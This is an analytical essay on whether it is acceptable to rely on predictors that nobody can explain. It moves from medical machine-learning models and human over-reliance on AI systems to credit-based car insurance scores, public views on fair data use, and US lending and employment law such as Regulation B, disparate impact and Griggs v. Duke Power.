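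Another network, called Deep Patient, predicts dozens of diseases from medical records. It did worse than expected on diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test does little to predict who has the disease. This suggests that some of its other successes depend on which tests doctors chose to order. Sullivan concludes that Deep Patient shows such predictions are possible and gives researchers patterns to investigate, but doesn't yet explain why anyone falls ill.

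The last network guessed from dating-site photographs whether people were gay or straight. Given five photographs each of a gay and a straight person, it correctly identified the gay person 91 percent of the time for men and 83 percent for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones in the womb shape both faces and sexual orientation. But they acknowledged that the network also used grooming and poses, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan finds little other evidence for the proposed link, so we can learn almost nothing about the origins of sexual orientation from the network's accuracy.

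The recruitment rule about web browsers fits her account well because it is very simple but still unexplained. Simplifying a model does not supply the missing research.

Sullivan's argument is weaker where people don't know which link to investigate. The researchers who studied sudden cardiac death could look for scarring in the heart only after they learned that their network responded to a slurred spike in the ECG. Until then, the network's opacity was an obstacle. Sullivan partly allows for this, since she thinks researchers need a rough idea of what a network responds to, but a rough idea may not be enough to design a study.

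Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions the comparison with simple models like Schelling's and treats machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without explaining it. Sullivan herself notes in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* that Schelling began with a hypothesis about why people move, whereas a machine learning model begins with data. A researcher who wants to test the link therefore also has to come up with the hypothesis.

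Sullivan asks about understanding, which a hospital might not need. A model can predict well even when there is little evidence linking it to the causes of disease. But before a hospital trusts the model with new patients, it needs to know whether the predictions depend on the patients themselves or on their doctors' habits, and the missing evidence would also show that.

### Accurate systems and bad decisions

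Two papers from 2026 take the argument in opposite directions, though neither discusses the other. Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, and argues that people should still want explanations. He reasons that a system seldom makes an important decision by itself. Usually a person decides after seeing its output, so the outcome depends on how that person uses it. People often rely on accurate systems too little or too much, and he expects good explanations to help correct this.

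There is plenty of evidence that people can fail to benefit from an accurate system. In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and then saw the answers of a system that was right 86 percent of the time. When the system disagreed with them, they kept their own answer in 72 percent of cases. They got 53.9 percent right, compared with 55.5 percent for a group that had no help.

Other people rely on a system too much. In a study of 181 professional recruiters who assessed 44 job candidates, those given an 85 percent accurate system did worse than those given a 75 percent accurate one. The recruiters with the better system spent less time on the task, apparently because they trusted it to do the work. In another study, 758 management consultants worked either alone or with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model. On a business problem that GPT-4 handled badly, the consultants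 who used it did 23 percent worse than those who worked alone, and a short training session made the loss larger.

These results give much weaker support to a demand for explanations. Buijsman acknowledges that in most experiments, showing people which features mattered did little or nothing to improve their decisions. He replies that the people in these studies didn't come to understand the system either, so the experiments tested bad explanations. That may be true, but it leaves him with only a few positive results. In one, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw its explanations relied on it less than those who saw only its answers, and the second group kept trusting it after it started making more mistakes.

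Puzzles are a favourable case for explanations, because people can follow the steps and spot the wrong one. A doctor who is told that a model adds five percentage points for skin cancer has no steps to follow. If Buijsman is right about why explanations help, an unexplained correlation will be especially hard to use well, and explaining the model better won't solve the problem.

He also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results in practice despite these difficulties, nobody can object to it on the basis of outcomes. His argument therefore doesn't refute London's, but it means a hospital has to measure how patients fare when doctors use the model, rather than how often the model is right.

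Buijsman advises using opaque systems for different tasks. One system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests instead of identifying who has the condition. The doctor can then base the diagnosis on the test results. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system independently examined each woman's images, and if either flagged a woman, she went on to further checks. A health insurer let a system approve claims automatically but sent any claim it did not approve to an employee, who decided without the system's help.

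### Reasons for the decision instead of the model

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that a model can be trusted without an explanation as long as it is reliable and people can justify its use. They first try to separate trust from understanding. People trust paracetamol although scientists still don't fully know how it works, because they trust the trials and the regulators behind it. Understanding can also destroy trust. The paper's example is an otherwise fair program for allocating donated organs that everyone could understand but nobody would trust, because it reduces a patient's chances if the patient drives a red sports car.

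They then distinguish two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is what moved somebody to act, and a normative reason is one that counts in favour of the action. For example, a man who fears he has a blood-borne disease donates blood because he knows the blood service will test it. That motivating reason explains what he did. But he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk, so he had no good normative reason to donate.

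Programs that explain a model's output are meant to give something like the model's motivating reasons. Babic and colleagues argue that these programs usually fail, because they fit a simpler model to the output afterwards. They think people should ask for normative reasons instead, as a court of appeal does. An appeal judge considers whether the reasons in a ruling are sound, and normally doesn't investigate what went on in the first judge's mind. Likewise, a patient who is low on the list for a kidney should be told why that position is right, given how urgent each patient's need is and how likely each transplant is to succeed.

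The comparison with a court leaves out a reason to care about what drives a model. A judge's bad motive may do no harm in a case decided correctly, but whatever drove a model's output today will also drive its output for the next thousand patients. If the model relied on recognising the hospital's scanner, its correct answer about one patient is no reason to trust it after the hospital replaces the scanner. Babic and colleagues do require the model to be reliable, and the justification for using it has to depend mostly on that requirement. Establishing that a model is reliable raises the problems of shortcuts and outdated tests again.

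In the sports car example, Babic and colleagues also stipulate that the car is arbitrary, but when a correlation is unexplained, nobody knows whether the predictor is arbitrary. Suppose records showed that drivers of red sports cars died sooner after a transplant, and nobody knew why. The correlation might be due to chance, or the car might stand in for dangerous driving or for something about the patients' health. Whether a hospital has a good normative reason to use the car as a predictor depends partly on which of these is true, and the hospital can't find that out by moral reasoning.

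They don't settle what counts as a good enough justification, including how to weigh a fair procedure against fair results. What a decision-maker owes the person harmed by a decision is a separate question from whether the prediction is credible.

Although their conclusions differ, Babic and colleagues and Buijsman both want somebody to be able to give reasons for the decision, whether or not anyone can explain the model. They disagree about how much of the decision can rest on the model's output. Suppose the pneumonia model flags a patient because of skin cancer. On the justifiability view, a doctor could defend closer monitoring by saying that the model has been reliable for such patients, and that monitoring costs little and might save a life. Buijsman would prefer the model to prompt a test whose result the doctor can interpret.

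His solution is safer where such a test exists. An inspector can test a house for lead, and a cardiologist can monitor the heart of someone with a strange ECG. But a lender has no test that shows today whether an applicant will repay a loan in three years. If an unexplained feature lowers the applicant's score, the lender can't replace the prediction with more familiar evidence, and has to decide whether the prediction is a good enough reason by itself.

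## Is it fair to judge people by a feature nobody can explain?

American car insurers have had to answer this question since the 1990s, when they began charging more to drivers with poor credit records. These drivers cost insurers more in claims, but nobody knew why someone who pays a credit card bill late should be more likely to damage a car. A driver flagged as high-risk has more cause to ask for a reason than a hospital patient flagged as high-risk, because the patient may get extra care while the driver just gets a bigger bill.

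### Credit scores and car insurance

A credit score sums up a person's borrowing in one number. The formula typically covers late payments, how close the person is to their credit limit, how long they have had accounts and how often they have applied for new ones. Fair Isaac, which produces credit scores for lenders, released a version for home insurers in 1993 and another for car insurers in 1995. By 2007 all the major American car insurers used such scores.

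For *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), the sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied the resulting dispute using more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings. State regulators at first doubted that the scores predicted claims at all, and took several years to become convinced, partly because companies treated their models as trade secrets. But they also wanted to know why the scores worked.

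Insurers objected that nobody had ever asked them to explain why a factor predicts claims. Under their industry's principle, which most states had written into law, a price is fair if it matches the customer's expected costs. A lawyer for Allstate told Congress in 2003 that the company relied on the predictive power of credit-based scores, not on an explanation for it. At a hearing in Florida in 2009, the actuary Michael Miller said that past accidents don't cause future accidents either, and that every factor insurers use would fail if they had to prove why it predicts claims. He was right that insurers rarely have such proof, but a record of accidents is a sample of what an insurer wants to predict, so it needs less explanation than a record of credit card payments.

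The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, measured how insurance payouts vary with credit-based scores in *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a report to Congress. It used data from five insurers with a combined 27 percent of the market in 2000, and divided drivers into ten equal groups by score. For damage to other people's property, insurers paid out nearly twice as much on drivers in the lowest-scoring group as on those in the highest. After the FTC adjusted for age, driving history and other standard factors, insurers still paid out 1.7 times as much. Low-scoring drivers had more claims, but the claims were no larger.

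These are differences between groups, and most people in even the worst group make no claims. Under collision cover, which pays for damage to the driver's own car, the lowest-scoring tenth made 12 claims a year for every 100 cars, more than twice the rate of the highest-scoring tenth. At least 88 of those 100 cars therefore had no collision claim that year, but a higher price for low scores would apply to all 100.

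According to insideARM, Pamela Jones Harbour, one of the five FTC commissioners, voted against the report because she distrusted its data. But Texas regulators had already found the same pattern in data from six insurers, so the correlation doesn't depend on the FTC's dataset.

The FTC collected several possible explanations. Careful people may both pay their bills and drive cautiously. Money worries may distract drivers. People with low scores may drive each car further, perhaps because more people share it. They may also be unable to afford repairs.

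The FTC could test only the last of these. If badly maintained cars were the reason, scores should matter less for newer cars, which have had little time to develop faults. Among owners of the oldest cars, drivers with the lowest scores cost insurers 1.81 times as much as those with the highest. The ratio was 1.64 for middle-aged cars and 1.68 for the newest. Even if poor maintenance explained the whole difference between the ratios for the oldest and newest cars, it would account for only about a sixth of the extra cost of low-scoring drivers among the oldest cars. The FTC concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to tell which explanation, if any, was correct.

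The scores may also partly predict who makes a claim rather than who has an accident. At a congressional hearing in 2010, Al Green of Texas asked repeatedly whether the scores predicted accidents, and one witness finally said that he had seen no study showing it. Jay Bradford, the insurance commissioner of Arkansas, had pointed out a year earlier that a driver on the minimum wage has to claim for a few hundred dollars of damage, while a richer driver can pay for the repair without telling the insurer. This difference in claiming probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the FTC's figure of 1.7 concerns damage to other people's property, and the owners of that property have a reason to claim whether the policyholder is rich or poor.

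### Good customers with bad scores

Policymakers cared about the explanation because it affected who was to blame. Kiviat found that many of them would accept higher prices for people who were careless in general, but not for people who filed more claims because they were poor. Both explanations fit the same correlation, so statistics showing that the scores worked could not settle the argument.

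They also asked why people had low scores, and some of the reasons had little to do with conduct. During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks cut many customers' credit limits. This lowered the scores of people who had not changed their behaviour, because the same debt was now a larger share of their limit. Some models also counted missing information against a driver. John Oxendine, the insurance commissioner of Georgia, asked how an insurer could penalise someone because it didn't know how much they owed. The figure was usually missing because a lender had failed to report it.

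Racial differences in the scores made the question harder. More than a quarter of African Americans in the FTC's data had scores in the lowest tenth. The FTC found that the scores acted only slightly as a proxy for race, but some policymakers replied that discrimination in lending and housing had helped produce the low scores.

Few states banned the scores. Most made exceptions instead. An association of state legislators drafted a model law, which 29 states adopted in whole or in part, listing events for which insurers should make allowances. They include:

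- a serious illness or injury, or one in the immediate family
- the death of a spouse, child or parent
- divorce
- identity theft
- losing a job involuntarily for three months or more
- military deployment overseas.

Other rules protected conduct that legislators approved of. Frequent applications for credit lower a score, but somebody who asks four banks for a mortgage quote may just be looking for the best deal. The model law therefore required insurers to count all mortgage enquiries within 30 days as one.

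Kiviat concludes that policymakers objected when a prediction grouped people they thought had behaved well with people they thought had behaved badly, or when the likely explanation meant charging people for something that wasn't their fault. Their objections didn't depend only on whether people had control, since they also objected in cases of divorce and military service, which people can choose. Her evidence comes mostly from public hearings and documents, so it shows more about the arguments policymakers thought worth making than about their private motives.

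Nobody knew whether the exceptions would make prices more or less accurate, because nobody knew why the scores work. Suppose a woman's score falls because she missed some payments after her husband died. If scores work because careful people are careful about everything, she is as safe a driver as before, and an insurer that ignores the fall will predict her claims better. If they work because money worries distract drivers, she may be a higher risk for a while, and other customers will cover the cost of sparing her. Many people would want to spare her either way. Insurers could find out whether the exceptions make prices more accurate by counting the claims of drivers who qualify for one.

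### What the public thinks is fair

Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, asked each person in a nationally representative sample of 1,095 American adults to rate how fair it would be for a car insurer to use 16 kinds of data to predict claims, and for a lender to use 16 kinds to predict who would fail to repay on time. Kiviat told them that, according to the companies' statistical analysis, every item helped to predict the outcome.

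People's answers depended heavily on what the company wanted to predict. Seventy-five percent thought it somewhat or very fair for a car insurer to use speeding tickets, but only 33 percent thought so for a lender. For credit reports and scores, 36 percent thought it fair for a car insurer and 68 percent for a lender. About three-quarters thought it unfair for a car insurer to use grocery purchases, which were rated among the least fair kinds of information, near race and sex.

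Other items divided people. Thirty-six percent thought it fair for lenders to consider how many addresses an applicant had lived at in the past five years, and 37 percent thought it unfair. The 1980 credit-scoring system that gave new arrivals more points than people who had stayed three years used a closely related feature.

People who thought an item was fair mostly explained that it was related to the outcome. Some accepted the statistics as enough, but far more gave their own reason, such as that people who pay other bills on time will probably repay a loan. The most common objection was that an item grouped together people who deserved different treatment. About half thought it was fair to track how sharply people brake and turn, but only about 30 percent said the same about tracking when they drive. One respondent wrote, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer."

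These answers describe what people find acceptable, and a plausible explanation can change that even if it is unconfirmed. For example, someone might accept the use of credit scores because they believe responsible borrowers must be responsible drivers, an explanation the FTC could not confirm. The survey also didn't mention who would pay more or less if a company used the data, which might have changed some answers.

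### Do people need reasons?

Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people need explanations to protect their own interests. She calls this informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, adapting to them, and getting mistakes corrected. Her argument covers institutions that people can't realistically avoid. For example, schools in Washington, D.C., rated teachers with a complex, secret model and dismissed some of those who scored badly. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it couldn't explain.

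Knowing the rule can be enough to expose a mistake. The Australian government used a program to find people who had received too much in welfare payments. It averaged each person's annual income across every fortnight of the year. Suppose somebody earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The program would count 1,000 dollars of income in every fortnight, even those when the person earned nothing, and the government could demand the benefits back. A seasonal worker who was told this rule could see why it was wrong.

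Often people also need to know the reason for a rule. In Vredenburgh's example, an employer rejects an applicant because of her credit score. She can't argue effectively against the decision unless she learns that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, which is a doubtful assumption. And to improve their chances, people need to know what causes the outcome the decision-maker cares about.

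An employer who prefers applicants who use Firefox could publish that rule, but could not explain why the other applicants were a worse choice or what they should change besides their browser. A company that acts on an unexplained correlation therefore leaves people unable to improve or object, even if it hides nothing.

Vredenburgh also considers whether explanations would cost too much. Simple ones may be too vague to help, while tailoring one to each person would be very expensive. She answers that institutions need to give only a general description of their rules and the reasons for them, and that experts could help to provide it free of charge. This could work for an inscrutable model, because programmers can often find a simpler set of rules that gives similar results. But when a correlation is unexplained, nobody yet knows the most important reason for the rule. The institution would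 have to pay for research that might fail or give up the predictor, and either burden is much harder to call tolerable.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people in most cases have no right to most kinds of explanation. Some protections work without an explanation. If a driver's credit record shows a bankruptcy that never happened, the driver can have it corrected and ask for a new price, even though nobody knows why bankruptcies predict claims. But a correction helps only people whose records are wrong. Someone with an accurate record and a low score would have to drive for years without a claim to show that the insurer had misjudged them.

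In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018) focus on what companies infer about people from their data. For example, Facebook may be able to infer that a user is gay or about to attempt suicide, and other companies have used Facebook data to decide who gets a loan. Wachter and Mittelstadt worry that people can't predict, understand or refute such inferences. They propose requiring organisations to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable. People could then challenge unreasonable inferences.

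Car insurers could show reliability with their claims records. They would find it harder to show that the inference is acceptable, because that is what they and the legislators disagreed about. None of these requirements explicitly demands a known mechanism, so an insurer could argue that a score is relevant because it predicts claims. Most of the people in Kiviat's survey would not have been satisfied with that argument. Under the proposal, a company would still have to defend its predictor before using it on anyone, and it could not do so if it had never tested the predictor on new customers.

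### When everyone uses the same strange rule

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision by one company usually doesn't wrong anybody. They consider several meanings of "arbitrary" and settle on calling a decision arbitrary when it doesn't serve the decision-maker's own aims. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but they think applicants have no general right to a sensible employer. They make exceptions where people have other rights at stake, as in criminal justice.

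By this definition, an unexplained predictor that works is not arbitrary, because it helps the company that uses it. But the company may be unable to tell whether its predictor works or reflects only chance or a shortcut, which would make it arbitrary.

Creel and Hellman are concerned about many companies using the same system. Suppose that ten employers each reject one qualified applicant in ten for an arbitrary reason. If their reasons are unrelated, the chance that all ten will reject a particular qualified applicant is one in ten billion. If they all use the same software, the chance is one in ten, and the rejected applicants can't get a job from any of them. More than a third of the hundred largest American companies used the same firm, HireVue, to screen candidates. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of so many opportunities needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule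 doesn't provide. They recommend making the systems less uniform, for example by adding some randomness to their decisions.

Separate models can cause the same problem if they rely on the same data. In 2005 the fifteen largest car insurers had 72 percent of the American market, and all used credit-based scores. Many had built their own models, so their prices could differ, but a driver with a poor credit record would have had trouble finding a large insurer that ignored it.

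*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues that respect for people requires even a single company to have a good reason for a decision that matters a great deal to them, whether or not they could apply elsewhere. A lender who chose borrowers by the colour of their shoes would fail to take applicants' interests seriously. This objection is weaker when a strange feature does predict repayment, because the lender then has a reason, though not one that the applicant will find satisfying.

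### Replies in defence of the predictor

A familiar feature can be just as unfair as a strange one. The textbook chapter gives the example of a very skilled driver who pays more for insurance because she owns a bright red sports car, a type of car that is often in accidents. The rule is easy to understand, but it is still wrong about her. Insurers have also long charged men and women different prices, although people don't choose their sex, and attempts to restrict this in the 1970s and 1980s mostly failed.

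An explanation can make a feature look worse. In the nineteenth century, life insurers charged black Americans more because they died younger on average. By the 1880s some states had forbidden this, even though the prediction was correct. Learning that poverty and discrimination shortened their lives gives us a reason to object to the higher price. So people who ask for an explanation may want grounds to reject the predictor, and finding out why credit scores work would not necessarily help the insurers who use them.

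Peters's reply about scientists, that human judgement is opaque too, also comes up in debates about fairness. The textbook chapter answers that organisations, not lone individuals, have usually made decisions about loans, jobs and university places, and have used rules, written reasons and appeals. It quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that we require people to give reasons precisely because their minds are inscrutable and prone to error. This is a good argument against exempting machines from such procedures, but it doesn't show that the reasons people give are the real ones. A bank manager who invents a respectable reason may treat applicants no better than a lender who admits to relying on a correlation.

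The most practical reply is that if insurers can't charge more for a risk they can predict, other customers have to pay for it. The FTC estimated that using credit scores would lower the predicted cost of insuring 59 percent of drivers, typically by 13 percent, and raise it for 41 percent, typically by 16 percent. If prices follow costs, most drivers would pay more under a ban on using the scores. In 2006, polls suggested that Oregon voters would approve such a ban. Insurers spent 5 million dollars on a campaign against it, and Kiviat reports that they turned public opinion by arguing that people with good credit should not have to subsidise people with bad credit.

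That argument assumes that people deserve their low prices as much as others deserve their high ones. Some people have good scores because their parents paid their bills, or because they have never been seriously ill. Kiviat notes that both sides argued over what each driver deserved and rarely asked whether everyone should share the cost, an older idea of what insurance is for. For someone who holds that older view, even a perfect explanation of the scores wouldn't settle whether to use them.

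Refusing strange predictors can also shut people out. David Woodward, a Michigan legislator, complained in 2002 that his grandparents could pay more for insurance because they had always used cash and so had little credit history. Lenders who rely only on credit history also struggle to assess people who have never borrowed. Counting rent payments could help some of them, and about three-quarters of the people in Kiviat's survey thought it fair for lenders to do so.

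Suppose a lender found that applicants without a credit record were more likely to repay if they had installed their own web browser. If it used this correlation only to approve people it would otherwise have turned down, some of them would get their first loan, and the applicants it still refused would be no worse off. If it used the correlation to reject people with good credit records, they would lose loans they could otherwise have had, and nobody could tell them why.

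## What does the law require of an unexplained correlation?

If an American lender turned people down because of their web browser, it would have to tell them so, but it would not have to explain, or even know, why the browser was a useful predictor. Other rules in America and Europe may require a company to test a predictor, disclose it or defend its effects on different groups, but they seldom require anyone to find out why it works.

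### What lenders may use

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, first passed in 1974, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the act's detailed rules, called Regulation B, and an official commentary on them. Under *Comment for 1002.6*, as it stood in December 2026, a lender "generally may consider any information obtained", apart from a few barred items. The information doesn't need an obvious connection with repaying a loan.

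Regulation B also has a category for scoring systems that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The Federal Reserve keeps a parallel version of the regulation, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022) lists its four conditions:

- The data come from comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable recent period.
- The developers built the system to judge creditworthiness in the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts.
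- They developed and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it to keep it predictive.

A lender can meet all four conditions without knowing why a factor is predictive, and it can also use a score that doesn't meet them. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* explains that the conditions determine which systems may use age as a predictor. Other systems may consider age only to assess something else, such as whether an applicant's income will last until the end of the loan. Lenders who test their systems therefore have more freedom to use age than those who rely on judgement. But even a tested system must treat applicants aged 62 or over at least as well as younger ones, whatever the data show.

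Revalidation helps catch patterns that fade. The CFPB suggests checking how many borrowers in each score band fall behind on payments, or whether recent applicants differ from those used to validate the system. Like the AUC, these checks apply to the score as a whole, so a useless feature could go undetected.

The CFPB rules out statistical reasoning for some kinds of income. A lender that considers income from part-time work, alimony, retirement benefits or public assistance must assess it "on an individual basis, not on the basis of aggregate statistics". Suppose a lender's records show that alimony payments stop early twice as often as wages do. The lender still can't mark down an applicant's alimony for that reason. It has to check whether her own payments have arrived reliably.

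### What lenders must tell people

A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant its principal reasons or how to get them. But under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence". This text was still in place in August 2026, after the CFPB's latest changes to Regulation B.

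The lender must also name a factor even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The CFPB's example is the age of the applicant's car. The commentary refers only to what is clear to the applicant, and it doesn't require the lender to understand the connection.

A correct notice can still mislead. The 1980 scoring system gave 39 points to people who had just moved in and 27 to people who had stayed for two years. If the lender refused a two-year resident and gave "length of residence" as the reason, she would probably conclude that she should stay put, even though moving house would have raised her score at once.

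Lenders also have some choice over which reasons to give. The CFPB lets them compare an applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who barely passed. Suppose an applicant got 27 points for residence and 10 for her car, while those who barely passed averaged 31 and 22. She fell short by 4 points on residence and 12 on the car, so the car would come first. The CFPB also allows lenders to compare her with all applicants, which could change the order of the reasons.

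### When a predictor hurts one group more

Until 2026, Regulation B also recognised an "effects test", usually called disparate impact. It applied when a practice that looked neutral harmed a protected group more than others, even if the lender didn't intend this. The lender then had to show a "legitimate business need" (Steptoe, *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*).

The CFPB removed the test in April 2026. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the act itself does not mention effects. The Federal Reserve had based the test on congressional reports from the 1970s, which said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and adopted it unchanged.

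Under the new commentary, a neutral factor is unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and somebody designed or applied it intending to favour or harm people on that basis. Suppose a rule about web browsers turns away 30 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of white applicants. Under the old test, the lender would have had to justify the rule. Now anyone challenging the rule would have to prove intent, which is difficult when a computer found the pattern and nobody knows why it works.

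This also gives lenders a reason not to investigate why a predictor works. A lender that kept using a predictor after discovering that it worked only as a proxy for race would have created evidence against itself, so it would be safer not to look.

The change took effect on 21 July 2026, but courts may reverse it. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. The two sides will exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second lawsuit on 29 October.

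Disparate impact remains in parts of American lending law. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* still contained the effects test in September 2026, although the Federal Reserve now writes these rules mainly for car dealers.

States can also apply their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over claims that its model harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. One of the disputed features was the average default rate among people who had attended the applicant's college.

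### Must there be an obvious connection?

Some regulators have suggested that data used in lending should have a "nexus" with creditworthiness, meaning an evident connection. Most of these suggestions appear in speeches, reports and guidance, not binding rules. Kesari and Verstraete collected the different wordings. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wanted a "concrete" nexus. One Federal Reserve official wanted a "sufficient" nexus and another an "obvious" one. Others have written of a "logical", "close" or "significant" nexus.

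These may all be attempts to express the same idea, but Kesari and Verstraete warn that judges tend to treat different adjectives as different tests. American courts already use nexus tests for questions as varied as state taxes, wetlands and guns found near drugs. In a 2012 case about an injured oil worker, Justice Scalia called "substantial nexus" an "indeterminate phrase that lacks all pedigree".

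"Nexus" also covers several separate concerns. A regulator who finds no nexus may mean that the feature doesn't predict the outcome, that it is a proxy for race, that applicants can't understand it, or that it doesn't cause the outcome. A lender could answer the first concern with held-out data, but that wouldn't help with the others.

In practice, regulators have preferred financial data. In 2019 several agencies jointly advised that cash-flow data might carry lower risks because they relate directly to how people manage their finances. The CFPB has distinguished rent and cable TV payments from education, occupation and social media use. Kesari and Verstraete point out that occupation is closely related to income, so this distinction is less clear than it looks.

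Kesari and Verstraete object to a nexus test mainly because it favors predictors with a plausible explanation. In their example, a lender could argue that scrolling quickly through an online contract shows carelessness about legal obligations. But if fast scrollers repaid more reliably, the lender could argue just as well that they had borrowed before and knew the terms. Kesari and Verstraete want regulators to measure accuracy and to use intuition for debating what is fair.

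This argument is convincing about accuracy. The stronger case for a nexus test is that it helps applicants, who can dispute or improve a record of late rent more easily than a scrolling speed. But if that is the purpose, regulators could ask directly whether applicants can understand and change the feature.

The OCC's 2023 handbook treated systems using data without a concrete nexus as carrying a higher risk of unfair lending. It did not ban such data, but examiners might look at those systems more closely. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the OCC has since removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and postponed fair lending examinations. A bank with an unexplained predictor therefore has less reason to worry about that scrutiny than it did in 2023.

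Banks also have to consider guidance on model risk, the danger of losing money or making bad decisions because a model is wrong. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC advised banks to check that a model's design was sound and consistent with published research, to compare its predictions with outcomes, and to let independent staff challenge it. If no research could account for a predictor, its place in the model's design would have been awkward to defend, even if the predictions matched outcomes. According to Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections*, the federal banking agencies released revised guidance in 2026 that is more flexible and based on general principles.

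### Medical debt

Regulators sometimes reject a predictor because they think they understand it. In January 2025 the CFPB adopted a rule to remove medical bills from credit reports. Kesari and Verstraete argue that the main reason was fairness. Medical debt seems to predict missed payments, probably because people who can't pay a hospital may not be able to pay for a car either. But they often owe the money because they fell ill. Rohit Chopra, the CFPB's director at the time, said that illness shouldn't upend people's financial future.

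The CFPB also questioned whether unpaid medical bills predict later missed payments. Its 2014 study had found them less predictive than other unpaid bills, and the agency later argued that they had little or no predictive value. The American Bankers Association replied that the difference came from people who had since paid most of their medical bills. People whose medical bills were mostly unpaid looked much like other borrowers with the same score. Credit bureaus had already stopped reporting paid medical bills, so the 2014 finding may not apply to the debts that remained on credit reports.

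The rule never took effect. In July 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck it down at the joint request of the CFPB, which had new leaders by then, and the industry groups that had sued it. The judge found that the CFPB had exceeded its powers, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act allows credit bureaus to report medical debts if they conceal the details of the treatment. The ruling therefore didn't settle whether medical debt predicts repayment or whether it is fair to use it.

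### Hiring

American employment law comes closer to requiring a reason. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Duke Power Company in North Carolina required a high school diploma for all but its lowest-paid department, and later added two general aptitude tests. These requirements excluded far more Black than white workers. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer must show that such a requirement has a "manifest relationship" to the job, even if the employer didn't mean to discriminate.

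The Court treated "manifest relationship" as a requirement for evidence, though the phrase sounds like another nexus test. Duke Power had a plausible story that educated workers would improve the overall quality of its staff. The Court rejected the company's requirements because it had never studied whether they predicted performance, and employees without diplomas were doing their jobs well.

An employer with an unexplained predictor may have plenty of evidence that it works but can't say why. Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into the employment statute in 1991, requiring a practice with unequal effects to be "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". Guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978 let employers defend a selection method by showing that it correlates with performance at work, usually at the 0.05 significance level. The guidelines also warned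 employers to guard against chance findings if they had tried many predictors and kept the best.

Some scholars think the law should require more than a correlation. In *Incomprehensible Discrimination* (2017), James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich present their proposal as the ruling of a fictional court. Under that ruling, an employer whose model has unequal effects loses unless it can show that the model's scores correlate with job performance and explain why they do.

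Pauline Kim's proposal in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) focuses more on how the employer built the model. She points out that a model trained to find correlations with performance will naturally have them, so a correlation alone proves little. She would require the employer to show that the model is statistically valid and that no problem with its data or construction has biased the results. An employer could meet this standard without fully explaining the correlation, but it would have to rule out many of the ways a pattern can mislead.

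Selbst and Barocas object to treating the lack of an explanation as decisive, because some strange features are legitimate. Under Grimmelmann and Westreich's rule, an employer who couldn't explain why musical taste predicts performance would lose the case whether musical taste was a proxy for race or a real sign of ability.

The employer could get some evidence of whether music is only standing in for race by comparing employees of the same race. Suppose employees who like a certain kind of music stay for 24 months on average and the others stay for 20. If the gap disappears among both Black employees and white employees, music was only standing in for race. If the gap is still four months within each group, music carries some other information. That wouldn't prove the feature fair, because music might be standing in for something like family wealth, but a court could reasonably demand this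 check from an employer who couldn't explain why the feature predicts how long employees stay.

It makes sense to put the burden on the employer, which chose the feature and holds the records. A rejected applicant usually has neither the data nor the money to investigate. The disagreement is mostly about how much the employer should have to prove, and Kim's version of the burden is less likely to reject real discoveries.

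Federal enforcement has weakened here too. An executive order in April 2025 made it government policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and the agency that handles job discrimination complaints decided later that year to close its cases based only on unequal effects. But an executive order can't repeal the 1991 statute, and workers can still sue. In May 2025 a federal court in California let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective lawsuit claiming that Workday's screening software had disadvantaged them because of their age.

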